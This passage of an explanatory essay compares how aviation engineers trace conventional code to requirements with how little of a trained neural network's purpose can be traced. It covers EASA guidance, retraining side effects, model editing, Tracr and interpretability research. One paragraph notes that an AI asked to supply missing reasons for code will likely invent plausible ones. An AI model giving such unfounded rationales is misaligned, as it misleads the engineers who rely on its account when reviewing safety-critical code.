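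EASA also relies on "development explainability", its term for information that helps engineers understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the answer. A heatmap might show that the network's answer depended on a lamp post instead of the sign. But each heatmap covers only one image, whereas a reviewer who reads line 43 learns what the code does at every altitude above 45,000 feet.

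Werner and colleagues find that EASA offers only limited guidance on keeping links between the system's operating conditions, the network's narrower conditions and the network itself. The guidance is not yet law. EASA proposed detailed rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 the agency had not yet answered the public comments on these rules, and a further proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation. A third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

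These substitutes show where a network came from and how well it performs under listed conditions, but not the purpose of any of its parts. For some faults that may be good enough, or even better than tracing code to requirements, since a line of code can trace perfectly to a requirement and still be wrong. The function that brought down Ariane 5 was there because of a requirement inherited from Ariane 4. Test results from foggy airports are more direct evidence about fog than a complete trace table would be, but they are much weaker evidence about a condition that nobody listed.

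### Repairing code and retraining a network

Links to requirements are especially useful when something has to change. If the altitude program wrongly warns at exactly 300 feet, a programmer corrects one symbol in line 42 and repeats the tests that depend on it. If the sign detector misses signs through a wet lens, its developers will probably add images of wet lenses and retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, including those that helped it detect signs through a dry lens.

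*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model estimates altitude as a weighted average of the readings from two altimeters, whose errors are independent and equally large. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the second altimeter's errors become three times as large and the developers retrain the model, the best weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The first altimeter's weight nearly doubles, although the altimeter itself hasn't changed. If it later sticks, the estimate will be off by almost twice as much as it would have been with the old weights.

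Salay and colleagues add that retraining a large network on slightly different data can produce a very different internal structure, even if the network behaves similarly. Engineers then can't easily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

An unchanged test score can hide such changes. Summers and Dinneen's retrained classifiers disagreed on about a tenth of the test images. If one classifier replaced another with exactly the same accuracy, up to about 5% of all images could go from right to wrong, and an equal number from wrong to right. The developers would notice only if they compared the two versions image by image. Continuing training from the old weights usually changes less than starting again.

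In model editing, researchers try to keep the repair local by finding weights that strongly affect one fact in a language model and changing only those. A few such edits can work well. But Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied two leading methods many times to the same model. The model gradually lost earlier edits and some of its general abilities, and then deteriorated abruptly.

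Engineers can also leave the weights unchanged and put conventional code around the network. The correction table in aircraft collision avoidance works this way, and each entry is plainly there because the network was wrong at that grid point. The rule about 9-foot pedestrians is a cruder version of the same repair. Such repairs are as local as a change to line 42, but only if engineers can describe the inputs that need correcting.

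Under EASA's guidance, later changes can require a lot of work even when the network's task stays the same. To use an approved model at another airport, an applicant has to review the limits of its operating conditions and collect, label and check data again. A newer version of the training software requires no new data, but the applicant has to revisit the model's architecture and training requirements. A new compiler creates a similar burden for conventional aviation software. Changes to large programs can also have side effects, but developers can usually narrow down what to check by listing the modules that use the changed module's output.

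### Code with no known purpose, networks with one

Many companies depend on programs whose authors left long ago. Sometimes they have only the binary, which contains the processor's instructions without the names and comments of the source code. An engineer can work out from the altitude program's binary that it compares a number with 300, but not why the limit is 300 rather than 250. Such a program is still conventional code, and its behaviour can be analysed, but its design intent may be lost for good.

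AI-written programs raise a newer version of this problem. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote the Bun project's original code of about 535,000 lines in Rust in 11 days. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,675 hours to read that much code, well over a year of full-time work, so much of such a program could enter service before any person has understood it.

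Code with no recorded reasons still differs from a set of weights, because an engineer who doubts a particular function can open it and read it. If the code is a rewrite, the engineer can also refer to the old program. DO-178C requires a requirement behind each line, whether a person or a machine wrote it. An AI system asked to supply missing reasons afterwards will probably produce a plausible reason for a line, whether or not that is why the line is there. People who document old code can make the same mistake.

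Networks can also have a fully known design. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. One program sorts a list, and another counts how often each symbol occurs. Because the compiler sets the weights, a researcher can say which step of the program each part of the network carries out. The compiled network could have a trace table as good as the altitude program's.

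Design intent therefore depends on how someone produced the numbers, not on whether they belong to a network or to conventional code. A person planned what Tracr's weights do, whereas nobody planned the individual scores in the collision-avoidance table. Tracr doesn't solve the pedestrian problem, however, because someone first has to write the program it compiles, and developers train networks mostly for tasks where nobody can write such a program.

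Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing explanation from the trained weights. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113 by turning them into rotations and combining those. Researchers have been able to explain much less of what large models do. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a language model's reasoning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even with a complete explanation of this kind, engineers would be in the same position as after a thorough analysis of a compiled binary. They would know what each part does but would still have to decide whether any requirement calls for it.
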